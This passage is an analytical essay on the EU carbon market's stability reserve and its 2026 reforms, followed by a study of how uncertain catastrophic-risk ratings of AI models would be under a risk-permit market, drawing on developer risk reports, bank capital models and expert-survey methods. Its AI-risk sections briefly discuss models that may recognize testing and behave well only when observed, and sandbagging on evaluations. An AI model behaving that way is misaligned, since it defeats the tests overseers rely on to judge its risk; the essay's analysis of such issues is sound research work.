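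In *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors*, Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues (2024) compared actual prices with those from an economic model. They argue that the smaller supply alone cannot explain the tenfold rise in prices between 2017 and 2021. Their model matches the low prices before the reforms better when it assumes that firms look only a few years ahead, but it matches the later prices only when it assumes that firms plan decades ahead. They conclude that the reforms convinced firms that the EU meant to keep its long-term targets.

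This account is plausible and agrees with what happened when Parliament voted on backloading. But the model's estimate of how far ahead firms look is only the assumption that best fits the price. Something the model leaves out, such as the entry of financial investors, could have a similar effect on the price.

The two large drops in emissions, in 2009 and 2020, allow a rougher comparison. In the recession the allowance price fell from nearly €30 in the summer of 2008 to about €8 in February 2009 and took a decade to recover fully. In 2020 plants' emissions fell by about 11 percent, almost as much as in 2009. The price fell from about €25 to €15 in March, was back at its earlier level by the summer and ended the year above €30. The reserve probably helped, because traders knew it would absorb part of the new surplus. But the economy also recovered faster than after 2009, and in 2020 the EU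 was preparing a stricter climate target for 2030.

The effect on total emissions is less uncertain. Plants can never use the 3.2 billion invalidated allowances. Firms would probably have used most of them eventually otherwise, because they can bank allowances without limit and the cap was on course to reach zero around 2039.

### How the reserve changes the effect of national policies

Under a fixed cap, a country does not reduce Europe's emissions by closing a coal plant, because another firm buys the allowances the plant no longer needs and emits instead. Economists call this the waterbed effect. *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (Perino, 2018) showed that the reformed reserve changes this. When emissions fall, the surplus of allowances grows, the reserve takes part of it, and the EU cancels what the reserve takes.

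How much disappears depends on the date. Suppose a country avoids 10 million tonnes in one year, which adds 10 million allowances to the surplus. At 24 percent, the reserve takes 2.4 million of them in the first year, 24 percent of the remaining 7.6 million in the second, and so on. After n years the share it has taken is

1 − 0.76ⁿ,

or 24 percent after one year, 56 percent after three and 81 percent after six. Once the surplus falls below 833 million, the reserve stops taking allowances and other firms can use whatever is left. An early cut therefore lowers total emissions by more than a late one.

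The range added in 2023 makes the effect more erratic. Between 833 and 1,096 million, the reserve takes one more allowance for every extra allowance in the surplus. If Europe had emitted 10 million tonnes less in 2025, the surplus would have been 1,033.5 million and the reserve would have taken 200.5 million, including all 10 million allowances left unused by the cut. The same cut in a year with a surplus of 820 million would add nothing to the reserve. A government deciding whether to close a coal plant in 2027 or 2029 would have to forecast the European surplus to know how much either choice would help the climate.

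Governments don't have to rely on the reserve, because a country that closes a power plant may cancel a matching number of allowances from its own auctions. Countries have rarely done this, since they lose the auction price of each allowance they cancel. Germany has withheld 514,000 allowances in this way, worth about €41 million at €79 each. Holders of all kinds had also voluntarily cancelled just 739,044 allowances by the end of 2025.

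### Announced cuts that raise emissions

Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) describe a worse possibility in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*. A policy announced today that will reduce emissions later could increase total emissions.

Suppose a government announces that it will close its coal plants in ten years. Traders then expect lower demand for allowances and a lower price in the 2030s. Saving allowances for that decade becomes less attractive, so firms sell some now, the price falls, and plants emit more. With a fixed cap, this would only move emissions from the future to the present. With the reserve, the EU also withholds and cancels fewer allowances because firms have saved fewer.

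In a hypothetical case, a government's announcement that it will close its coal plants causes firms to use 40 million more allowances now, while the surplus is above 1,096 million. If the surplus stays above that level for three years, the reserve takes about 22 million fewer allowances (40 million × 0.56), and these stay available. When the plants close, the surplus is below 833 million, so the reserve takes none of the allowances they free. The announcement therefore raises Europe's total emissions over the whole period by about 22 million tonnes.

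The argument depends on firms reacting now to conditions a decade away. If they plan only a few years ahead, the announcement hardly changes how much they bank. If Sitarz and colleagues are right that the reforms made firms more farsighted, the reforms also made this perverse effect more likely. By contrast, a policy that takes effect soon, while the reserve is still taking in allowances, adds to the surplus in time for the EU to cancel part of it. Nobody has directly observed the green paradox in Europe's emissions, since that would require knowing what firms would have banked without the announcement.

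The paradox arises because firms hold many allowances both when there are too many and when they expect a shortage and save for it. If firms come to expect a very tight cap in the 2030s, they emit less and save more allowances. The surplus then grows, and the reserve withholds allowances when firms already expect scarcity. Perino, Willner and colleagues (2022) reviewed this problem in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Market Stability Reserve*. The reserve is better at countering a sudden fall in current demand, such as during a recession, than a change in what firms expect.

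The price makes it easier to tell the two situations apart, because it is low when firms think they have too many allowances and high when they fear a shortage. Before the reserve opened, *Price and quantity collars for stabilizing emission allowance prices* (Holt and Shobe, 2016) compared quantity-based and price-based rules in a laboratory experiment. Participants played firms that bought, used and saved allowances while random shocks changed how many they needed. In some sessions the supply changed when the bank of saved allowances became too large or too small, as under the MSR. In others the organizers kept the price between a floor and a ceiling. The price limits made prices steadier and the market more efficient than the quantity rule did.

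The experiment lasted hours rather than decades, and its participants were not power companies. It also tested an early version of the reserve, which withdrew 12 percent of the surplus and cancelled no allowances. The results provide little evidence about the 2018 reform, whose main effect may have been to convince firms that the EU would keep supply tight. But they support the narrower criticism that a rule based on the number of banked allowances is a poor way to steady a price. The EU also had a legal reason to avoid a price floor. Opponents could call it a tax, and EU tax measures need the agreement of every member state.

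### The 2026 changes to invalidation

By 2026 the EU had begun to worry about having too few allowances. On 1 April the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances immediately, so that the reserve could keep all those it took in. According to the European Parliament, the aim was a larger reserve that would provide a buffer if the market became tight after the mid-2030s. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission presented the change as a short-term measure linked to high and volatile energy prices. The legal site Mondaq observes that an instrument built in 2015 to remove a surplus now also has to serve industrial competitiveness and energy security.

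Parliament's environment committee wanted to keep invalidation but raise the threshold from 400 million to 650 million allowances in March 2027 (MLex, *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve*, 2026). Alexandr Vondra, who worked on the proposal for the conservative ECR Group, called this a missed opportunity to protect industry from price spikes. The member states agreed their position on 23 September, which the Council of the EU announced in *Marktstabilitätsreserve* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 20 October that keeps invalidation and sets the threshold at 700 million.

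Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, the Italian news agency Adnkronos reported. The Council still had to adopt it formally. The new threshold will apply as soon as the regulation enters into force, three days after its publication, according to Novak, in *EP schválil dohodu o posilnení trhovej stabilizačnej rezervy ETS*.

The date matters because the EU has been cancelling allowances on 1 January. The reserve held 400 million at the start of 2026. It takes in about 184 million from January to August, based on the previous year's count, and about 63 million from September to December, so it should hold about 647 million at the end of the year. The EU will cancel about 247 million of them if the old threshold still applies on 1 January 2027, and none if the new one does. Under the committee's version, the EU would have cancelled those allowances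 two months before raising the threshold.

The reserve releases these allowances only if the surplus falls below 400 million or the price rises very fast, so keeping them should have little immediate effect on the price. Ondřej Knotek, a Czech MEP who voted for the change, called it "cosmetic", according to Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS*. The long-term effect could be larger, because allowances that would have been invalidated can now return to the market. The change also weakens the effect that Perino described. When a country's emission cut sends allowances to a reserve that is below its threshold, the EU only stores them, and a plant may use them in the 2030s.

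### The wider reform proposed in July 2026

On 17 July the European Commission proposed broader changes to the market. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) presents them as a way to combine competitiveness with cost-effective emission cuts. The cap now falls each year by 4.3 percent of a fixed reference amount, and will fall by 4.4 percent from 2028. ICAP, a partnership of governments that run carbon markets, reports that the Commission wants to slow the decline to 3.7 percent from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 percent after that. Governments would then keep issuing allowances into the 2040s instead of stopping around 2039.

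The reserve would take 12 percent of the surplus instead of 24. The German research institute Öko-Institut dates this change to 2028, while the Cypriot news site Philenews gives 2031–2040. The limits of 833 million and 400 million allowances would also fall by 4 percent a year from 2029, as the market shrinks and power companies need fewer spare allowances. An analyst told S&P Global that traders had largely expected the lower rate, and that the surplus should be below 833 million by 2028. In that case, the rate would matter little at first.

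Sandbag's *EU ETS review* (2026) identifies three changes that would significantly affect supply and demand: the new reserve rules, the higher cap and up to 260 million additional allowances. Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that WWF and other analysts estimate the whole package would add about 2 billion tonnes of emissions. That would undo more than half of what invalidation had achieved by the end of 2024. *EU tiến gần thỏa thuận cải tổ thị trường carbon*, a report by the Vietnamese news agency's Tin Tức TTXVN, said in late November that environment ministers would discuss the package from 11 December and that a final deal was planned for early 2027.

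One of the proposals changes only how the Commission counts the surplus. Airlines have used more allowances than governments issued for aviation, and the official surplus leaves out this difference for 2012–2023. The Öko-Institut reports that including it would lower the count by 173 million allowances. For 2025, the new definition would give a surplus of about 850 million, and the reserve would take 17 million allowances instead of 190 million. Both counts use verified figures, and the new one is arguably more accurate because the airlines did use those allowances.

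## How uncertain the estimated catastrophic risk of one AI model is

The EU counts surplus allowances using figures that have already been checked. A plant's emissions are simple to calculate. An operator that burns natural gas multiplies the energy in the gas by about 0.056 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, so a million gigajoules produce about 56,000 tonnes. If the meter reads 2 percent too low, the emissions figure is also 2 percent too low, and a verifier can check the reading against the gas supplier's bills. A market in risk permits would need a similar figure for the probability that each AI model causes a catastrophe within a year.

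Banerjee and Raju point out that the same AI system may pose different levels of risk with different users and in different settings. For example, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released one new model in September 2026 under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the release, the two have identical weights, the numbers that training produces. Fable is available to everyone and blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. An assessor would have to decide whether to give this model one risk rating or two.

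### What a year without a catastrophe can show

Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a year. If p stays the same and the years are independent, the chance that n model-years pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

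p = 3/n.

| Model-years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the approximation gives 30%) |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 100 millionths |

To confirm a rating of 100 millionths for a typical model, 30 similar models would have to run for 1,000 years without causing a catastrophe. It would take about 3,000 years without an AI catastrophe to confirm that all models together stay below the hypothetical cap of 1 in 1,000 a year.

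A year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks the total yearly probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50 to 50.2 percent after one such year, and to 52.3 percent after ten. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that AI capabilities are improving faster than the techniques for controlling them, and that the lack of a disaster so far only modestly offsets this.

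The calculation is also too optimistic, because developers replace their models within months. If a developer withdraws a model after half a year, the upper bound on its risk is 99.8 percent. Combining the records of different models helps only if newer models are no more dangerous than older ones.

Aviation applies a much stricter standard. The American limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues note is equivalent to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Confirming it only from a record with no such failures would take three times as long, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously. Engineers instead work out which combinations of smaller failures would bring down an aircraft and estimate how often each one occurs. They can measure a valve's failure rate because valves fail often enough on a test bench,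 and other valves of the same type behave in much the same way. AI assessors can use the same method, but they have few such failure rates to put into it.

### When the argument behind the number is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a problem with very small probabilities in particular. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated its chance if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

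P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In one example, an expert's argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument is assumed to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe is assumed to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million. This makes the overall probability of catastrophe just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

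Improving the original calculation would not help much, because once the calculated risk is tiny, the total depends almost entirely on the chance that the calculation is flawed and disaster follows. At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). With the same 1 in 1,000 figures for a flaw and for disaster if there is one, the total would still be about one in a million. Both figures could be far too high for the collider, so this isn't an estimate of its danger.

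To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. One study estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though patients' lives may depend on them. Ord and colleagues use these figures only as a rough guide, because error rates differ between fields.

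They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, so that

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct).

For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, the model describes the positions and speeds of the asteroid and the planets, and the calculation gives the chance of a collision. Astronomers have tested the theory for centuries. No comparable theory predicts how a large AI model will behave in untested situations, so for AI the theory is probably the weakest of the three.

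The correction could be large at the level of risk permits. Take an AI model that its assessor rates at 100 millionths. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the assessor's argument is flawed, and that the yearly risk would then be 1 percent. The probability of a catastrophe is

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 595 millionths,

almost six times the rating. If the risk given a flaw is only 0.1 percent, the answer is 145 millionths. These figures are invented, and an official assessor would have little more to go on in choosing them.

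Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, extra uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it. But when an argument gives an extremely small probability, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for mistakes raises the estimate. The correction barely matters when the estimate is already 10 percent, so the problem is greatest for the models that an assessor considers almost safe.

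Another objection is that every estimate seems hopeless because the chance of a flaw never disappears. Their answer is to look for a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 0.25 percent. But independence is hard to achieve in AI testing. A critique of another Claude model's safety report, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, doubts that some of the tests measure what they are supposed to. It also raises concerns that models may recognize when someone is testing them and that very similar AI models act as judges. A model that behaves well only under observation could pass many different tests for the same reason.

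### What developers publish

Anthropic gives its conclusions about catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, still rated this risk very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

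In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*). The rating was based partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. The comparison saves work, but a mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one.

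Anthropic raised the rating in a risk report in August, and on 1 September it rated the alignment risk of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "low rather than very low". The wording shows that the two terms are neighboring steps on one scale, so the July and September ratings are comparable. However, Anthropic has not published the range of probabilities that each step covers. If "very low" covered everything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 (invented limits), a model could become a hundred times more dangerous and keep its rating, while the number of risk permits its developer needed rose from 10 to 1,000.

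Even a verbal risk rating can be wrong by accident. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the mistake by observing the models.

Anthropic attributed the August change to greater uncertainty, after it had disclosed incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Unlike a power station's emissions, a probability of catastrophe can rise because the assessor has become less sure, since it describes what the assessor knows as well as what the model might do.

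*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. When Anthropic found the gap, it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, because the estimate for that period had assumed that the safeguards were working. The commentary also reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its rating for automated research and development (R&D), because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

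In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating R&D was very low. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument using unpublished material from the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still have been very low. By September, Anthropic rated the risk as low and reported that METR's testing of the new model was consistent with that rating.

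Outsiders can at least study the structure of such an argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, sets out the August assessment as a series of claims. One of them, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, draws on four further claims. The commentary also warns that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is inherently hard to detect.

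How much confidence four supporting claims provide depends on whether the conclusion needs all of them or only one. Suppose each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others. If the conclusion needs all four, it has an 81 percent chance of being true. If any one is enough, the chance that all four fail is about 6 in a million. Readers who can't tell which case applies can't turn "very unlikely" into a number.

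OpenAI uses thresholds for what a model can do. In early August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and on 1 September it classed the model as Critical. Reaching such a threshold can change which safeguards a developer must use, but it does not show how likely somebody is to use the capability to cause a catastrophe.

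### Building a probability from smaller steps

Campos and colleagues would estimate the probability of harm from a model's capabilities by describing, step by step, how the harm could happen. For each step they would use test results where these exist and ask experts where they don't. One way to ask them is a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. The experts might be asked, for example, which cybersecurity task a model would have to solve to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points.

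This makes the reasoning easier to check, since an expert who rejects the final number has to say which step is wrong. But the uncertainty multiplies along with the probabilities. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 16 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the probability of catastrophe is 0.16⁵, or about 105 millionths. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, the true value for each step could be anywhere from 8 to 32 percent.

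| How the five errors combine | Resulting probability (millionths) |
|---|---|
| All estimates twice too high | 3 |
| Independent errors, typical range | 22 to 490 |
| All estimates half the true value | 3,355 |

Experts who have read the same papers and seen the same test results are likely to make similar mistakes, so the result could fall well outside the middle range. The calculation also covers only the scenario somebody thought of.

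Measuring a step directly can reduce the uncertainty, but usually by less than hoped. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory biology with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. They estimated that the help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The help may therefore have somewhat reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

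To apply this to a risk rating, suppose that novices have a 100-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a biological catastrophe without AI, and that this chance changes in proportion to their success in the laboratory. The central estimate is then that the model raises the chance by 40 in a million, and the interval runs from a decrease of 26 to an increase of 162 in a million. The proportionality is doubtful because an attack requires much more than laboratory skill. Newer models may also help more than those in the trial did.

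A permit market has to charge each developer for one particular estimate of risk, and 22 and 490 millionths lead to very different bills. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable can take less precision, because the decision is clear if even the lowest credible estimate is unacceptable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch, also without large statistical trials to rely on. People who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgment, and they can't avoid a choice by refusing to make one. This is a good argument against ignoring a danger because nobody can measure it, but it doesn't provide the single number that a permit market needs.

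### When banks estimated their own risk

A developer that had to pay for its estimated risk would have a reason to prefer a low estimate, just as firms in 2004 had a reason to report high emissions to the governments handing out allowances. Nobody has tested how AI developers would respond. There is good evidence on how banks respond, though, because some loans default every year and researchers can compare the banks' estimates with the outcomes.

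Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Before 2007 the requirement depended on broad categories of loans. Under Basel II, an international agreement introduced that year, a large bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. The rules had safeguards similar to some proposed for AI. Supervisors had to approve every model, and banks had to have used it internally for at least three years and validate it annually.

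*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied what happened in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 used the new approach and moved their loans to it in stages. For several years, the same bank therefore estimated default probabilities both for loans where the estimate determined how much capital it had to hold and for loans where it didn't.

| German banks with their own models, 2008–2012 | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not determine capital |
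|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range of yearly values | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were risky. If the actual default rates had determined the requirement, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

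The two groups of loans could have gone to different kinds of firms, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. A firm might borrow from two banks, only one of which had already moved its loan to the new rules. Estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not, which reduced the capital requirement by about 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

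The 2008 crisis can't explain this gap, since it affected both groups and the gap persisted through the recovery. The estimates also followed the banks' incentives. They were lower at banks that were short of capital, and the bias was largest for apparently safe borrowers, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. The bias seems to have been weaker for the few firms with an outside credit rating, which supervisors could compare with the bank's estimate.

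Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not lower the estimate for an existing borrower when a loan moved to the new rules. The bias was worse for loans granted after the reform, which suggests that the models became less reliable once capital requirements depended on them. The approved models were better than the others at ranking borrowers by their risk of default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. A cap on total risk could have the same fault, because it adds up the ratings, and the sum can be too low even if the ranking is correct.

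The comparison has limits, because a bank has thousands of loans and little reason to worry about one default, while an AI developer would itself suffer from a catastrophe and has a reputation to protect. Anthropic raised its own risk rating in August, but it did not have to buy permits for the increase. Its position was closer to that of the German banks when their estimates had no effect on capital, and those estimates were fairly accurate. We therefore can't tell from current AI ratings what developers would report if a higher number cost them money.

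### Limiting what a bank's own model can save

The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes international banking standards, restricted banks' use of their own models in *Finalising Basel III* (2017), which introduced an output floor. A bank first uses its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends. It then repeats the calculation with standard weights set by supervisors. The figure it uses must be at least 72.5 percent of the second result. If a bank's models give €50 billion and the standard weights give €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

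The Committee withdrew the banks' models altogether for some risks. One was operational risk, which includes losses from failed systems and fines for misconduct, because such losses are hard to predict. The Committee also concluded that low-default exposures "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly". These are loans to borrowers that seldom default, such as large companies, so a bank has few defaults to learn from. Catastrophic AI risk is a much more extreme case, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

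Governments have since applied the agreement differently. Most of it has been in force in the EU since 2025, and the Bank of England issued its final rules in January 2026, according to *Basel III*, a summary by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. In March 2026, American regulators proposed to stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk, as Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* explains. Banks could still use models for market risk, without an output floor. American regulators had fought hard to get output floors into the agreement, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*.

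A floor limits how much a bank gains from an optimistic model, but it has to be based on a reasonable standard estimate. Banking supervisors can set their weights using decades of data on defaults. An AI regulator could also set a minimum rating for every model above a certain size, but it would have no record of catastrophes to base that rating on.

### Asking many experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers share the job of estimating risk with the government and other experts. Developers of large models would have to join a government insurance program and pay a fee for every training run. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely they are. Developers would take part in the survey because they know things about their models that outsiders don't.

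Trout wants the fee to depend on risk because cruder fees do little to encourage care. The American government set the fee for a nuclear power station by multiplying the station's maximum output by a fixed rate, so an operator that spent more on safety paid the same fee as before.

Paying experts for accurate forecasts is impossible when the event may never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the researcher Dražen Prelec published in 2004, which needs no outcome. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In its basic form, this part of the score is

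log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share).

Suppose respondents predict that 20 percent of them will put a risk above 1 in 1,000, and 30 percent do. That answer scores log(30/20), or about +0.41. If they predict that 40 percent will call the risk negligible and only 20 percent do, that answer scores about −0.69. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do, so each respondent can expect the best score from answering honestly, provided enough others are honest too.

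Trout acknowledges that a developer has a competing reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate reduces its fee. He suggests either paying much more for good scores or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, a developer that understated the risk would lower only its competitors' fees. Most respondents would be independent experts. Developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, so Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

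Another weakness is that respondents must base their predictions on what they privately know, so Trout would bar participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one. That seems hard to enforce because researchers in this field often state their estimates in public. He also says the method needs more testing, though he finds the existing studies encouraging.

The survey may also be too coarse for rating individual models. In his sample question, Trout asks how likely a disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If all the questions were like this, a careful and a careless developer who used the same amount would receive the same estimate, a flaw Trout himself criticizes in the nuclear fees. To answer more specific questions, the experts would need to know each model and its safeguards well.

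A survey that works as intended rewards experts for answering honestly, but honest experts can still make the same mistake. Many carbon traders sincerely believed that allowances were scarce until the first verified emissions data appeared in April 2006, and a survey scored this way could have rewarded them for saying so.

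## Three ways a cap on catastrophe probability can fail to bind

If experts can all make the same honest mistake, a permit market that relies on their estimates can be wrong too. Whether its cap works depends on three quantities. Permits issued are the amount of risk the authority allows. Rated risk is the sum of the official ratings, which determines how many permits developers need. The permit price depends on these two quantities. The danger to the public depends on the third, true risk, which is the probability of a catastrophe that an unbiased assessor with complete information would estimate. Nobody observes true risk.

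The example from here on is invented. Each permit covers 0.01 percentage point of catastrophe probability a year, so 100 permits make a cap of 1 percent. These permits are a hundred times as large as those in the earlier example. The example assumes that the models' probabilities can be added. Banerjee and Raju similarly add the risks of one system's parts, and describe the sum as a working device, not a claim about causes.

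### An inflated baseline

Before the market opens, an assessor rates every covered model for the first time, and the ratings add up to 1.4 percent. The authority wants to cut that total by 10 percent, so it issues 126 permits. Auditors then examine the models more closely and conclude that developers need only 90. The other 36 permits go unused, and the price is near zero.

If the auditors are right, true risk is 0.9 percent and nobody has exceeded the cap of 1.26 percent, but the cut the authority wanted never happens. With a correct baseline, the authority would have issued 81 permits, and developers would have had to remove 0.09 percentage point of risk. The unused permits also let new models add another 0.36 percentage point before anyone has to pay for safety.

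An inflated baseline is the closest match to Europe's first phase, and a similar incentive could cause it. If the authority gives away permits in proportion to the first risk ratings, a developer gains from a high rating in the baseline year and a low one in every later year. The developer could let the assessor test a model with few safeguards, then add safeguards it had already planned. Selling the permits would remove this advantage for a single developer, but developers as a group would still prefer a high baseline if it led to a larger cap.

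### Ratings that are too low

Suppose the authority issues 100 permits and developers need 80 under their risk ratings. Twenty permits are left over, so the price is again near zero. But the true risk is three times the rated risk, or 2.4 percent against a cap of 1 percent. With accurate ratings, developers would need 240 permits and the price would be high. Risk exceeds the cap from the first day, even though the permit registry shows every developer in compliance.

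The factor of three is an assumption, but a much smaller error would also take true risk past the cap, since the ratings only have to be more than a fifth too low. Behn and colleagues found that German banks' estimates were 22 to 29 percent too low. If AI ratings were too low by the same margin, models rated at 80 permits would really need between 103 and 113.

Errors in different ratings might partly cancel out, but some would shift every model's rating in the same direction. *Dark Speculation* (2025) says that the main limitation of current AI risk analysis is that analysts cannot list the large-scale harms to which they should assign probabilities. If an assessor rates a model by adding up the scenarios on a list, a missing scenario makes the rating too low, and the same scenario will probably be missing for every model. For example, if five models are each rated at 16 permits and the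 assessor has overlooked a scenario worth another 32 permits for each, the correct total is 240 permits instead of 80.

Appeals could introduce another bias. Suppose ten models each have a true risk of 10 permits. The assessor rates five of them 3 permits too high and five 3 permits too low, so the total of 100 is correct. The developers with high ratings appeal and win, while the others have no reason to appeal. The assessed total falls to 85, although every correction was justified and the true total is still 100. European governments also made one-sided corrections when they let plants drop years of unusually low emissions from their baselines, but those corrections raised the total.

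### A new rating method

In the third case, developers' models will need 110 permits in the coming year and the authority has issued 100. Developers must remove 0.1 percentage point of rated risk, so permits have a price. Before the year begins, the assessor adopts a new method that halves every rating. The same models now need 55 permits, and developers can bank the other 45.

If the old method was right, true risk is 1.1 percent, slightly above the cap, and developers no longer have to reduce it. If the new method is right, true risk is 0.55 percent, and the cap had been stricter than the authority intended. No measurement can show which method is better, so the authority cannot tell whether the change hides a breach.

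Banking can turn a small breach into a large one. After two such years, developers hold 90 spare permits. In the third year they could surrender 190, enough to cover a risk of 1.9 percent by the new method and 3.8 percent by the old one. Unlike a banked carbon allowance, which always covers one tonne, a banked risk permit can cover a different amount of risk when the rating method changes.

An assessor could hardly promise never to change its method, because the methods are still immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research that explicitly deals with risk measures for the most advanced AI, and no specific guidance on how to present estimates so that they are useful for decisions but still show the uncertainty. A single risk may arise from a family of interacting scenarios, and it is unclear whether to express it as one number or several.

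| | Inflated baseline | Understated ratings | New rating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits issued | 126 | 100 | 100 |
| Permits needed | 90 | 80 | 55 |
| Permits left over | 36 | 20 | 45 |
| Cap | 1.26% | 1% | 1% |
| True risk | 0.9% | 2.4% | 0.55% or 1.1% |
| Is true risk above the cap? | No | Yes, from the start | Only if the old method was right |

In all three cases, the permit price is near zero if developers expect the surplus to last. If they can bank permits and expect to release much riskier models soon, they will pay something for a spare permit, as European firms did for spare allowances after 2008. A positive price therefore wouldn't show that the cap currently binds or that the ratings are accurate.

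### The median and the mean

Ratings can also be too low because of the statistic the authority chooses. Suppose an assessor's middle estimate for a model is 0.05 percent a year, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that the true value lies between 0.005 and 0.5 percent, a factor of ten each way. If the estimate is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), with σ = ln 10 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.40.

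The divisor is 1.645 because 90 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its center. The mean is about 2.7 times the median, or 0.13 percent. The developer needs 5 permits if the rating is the median and 13 if it is the mean.

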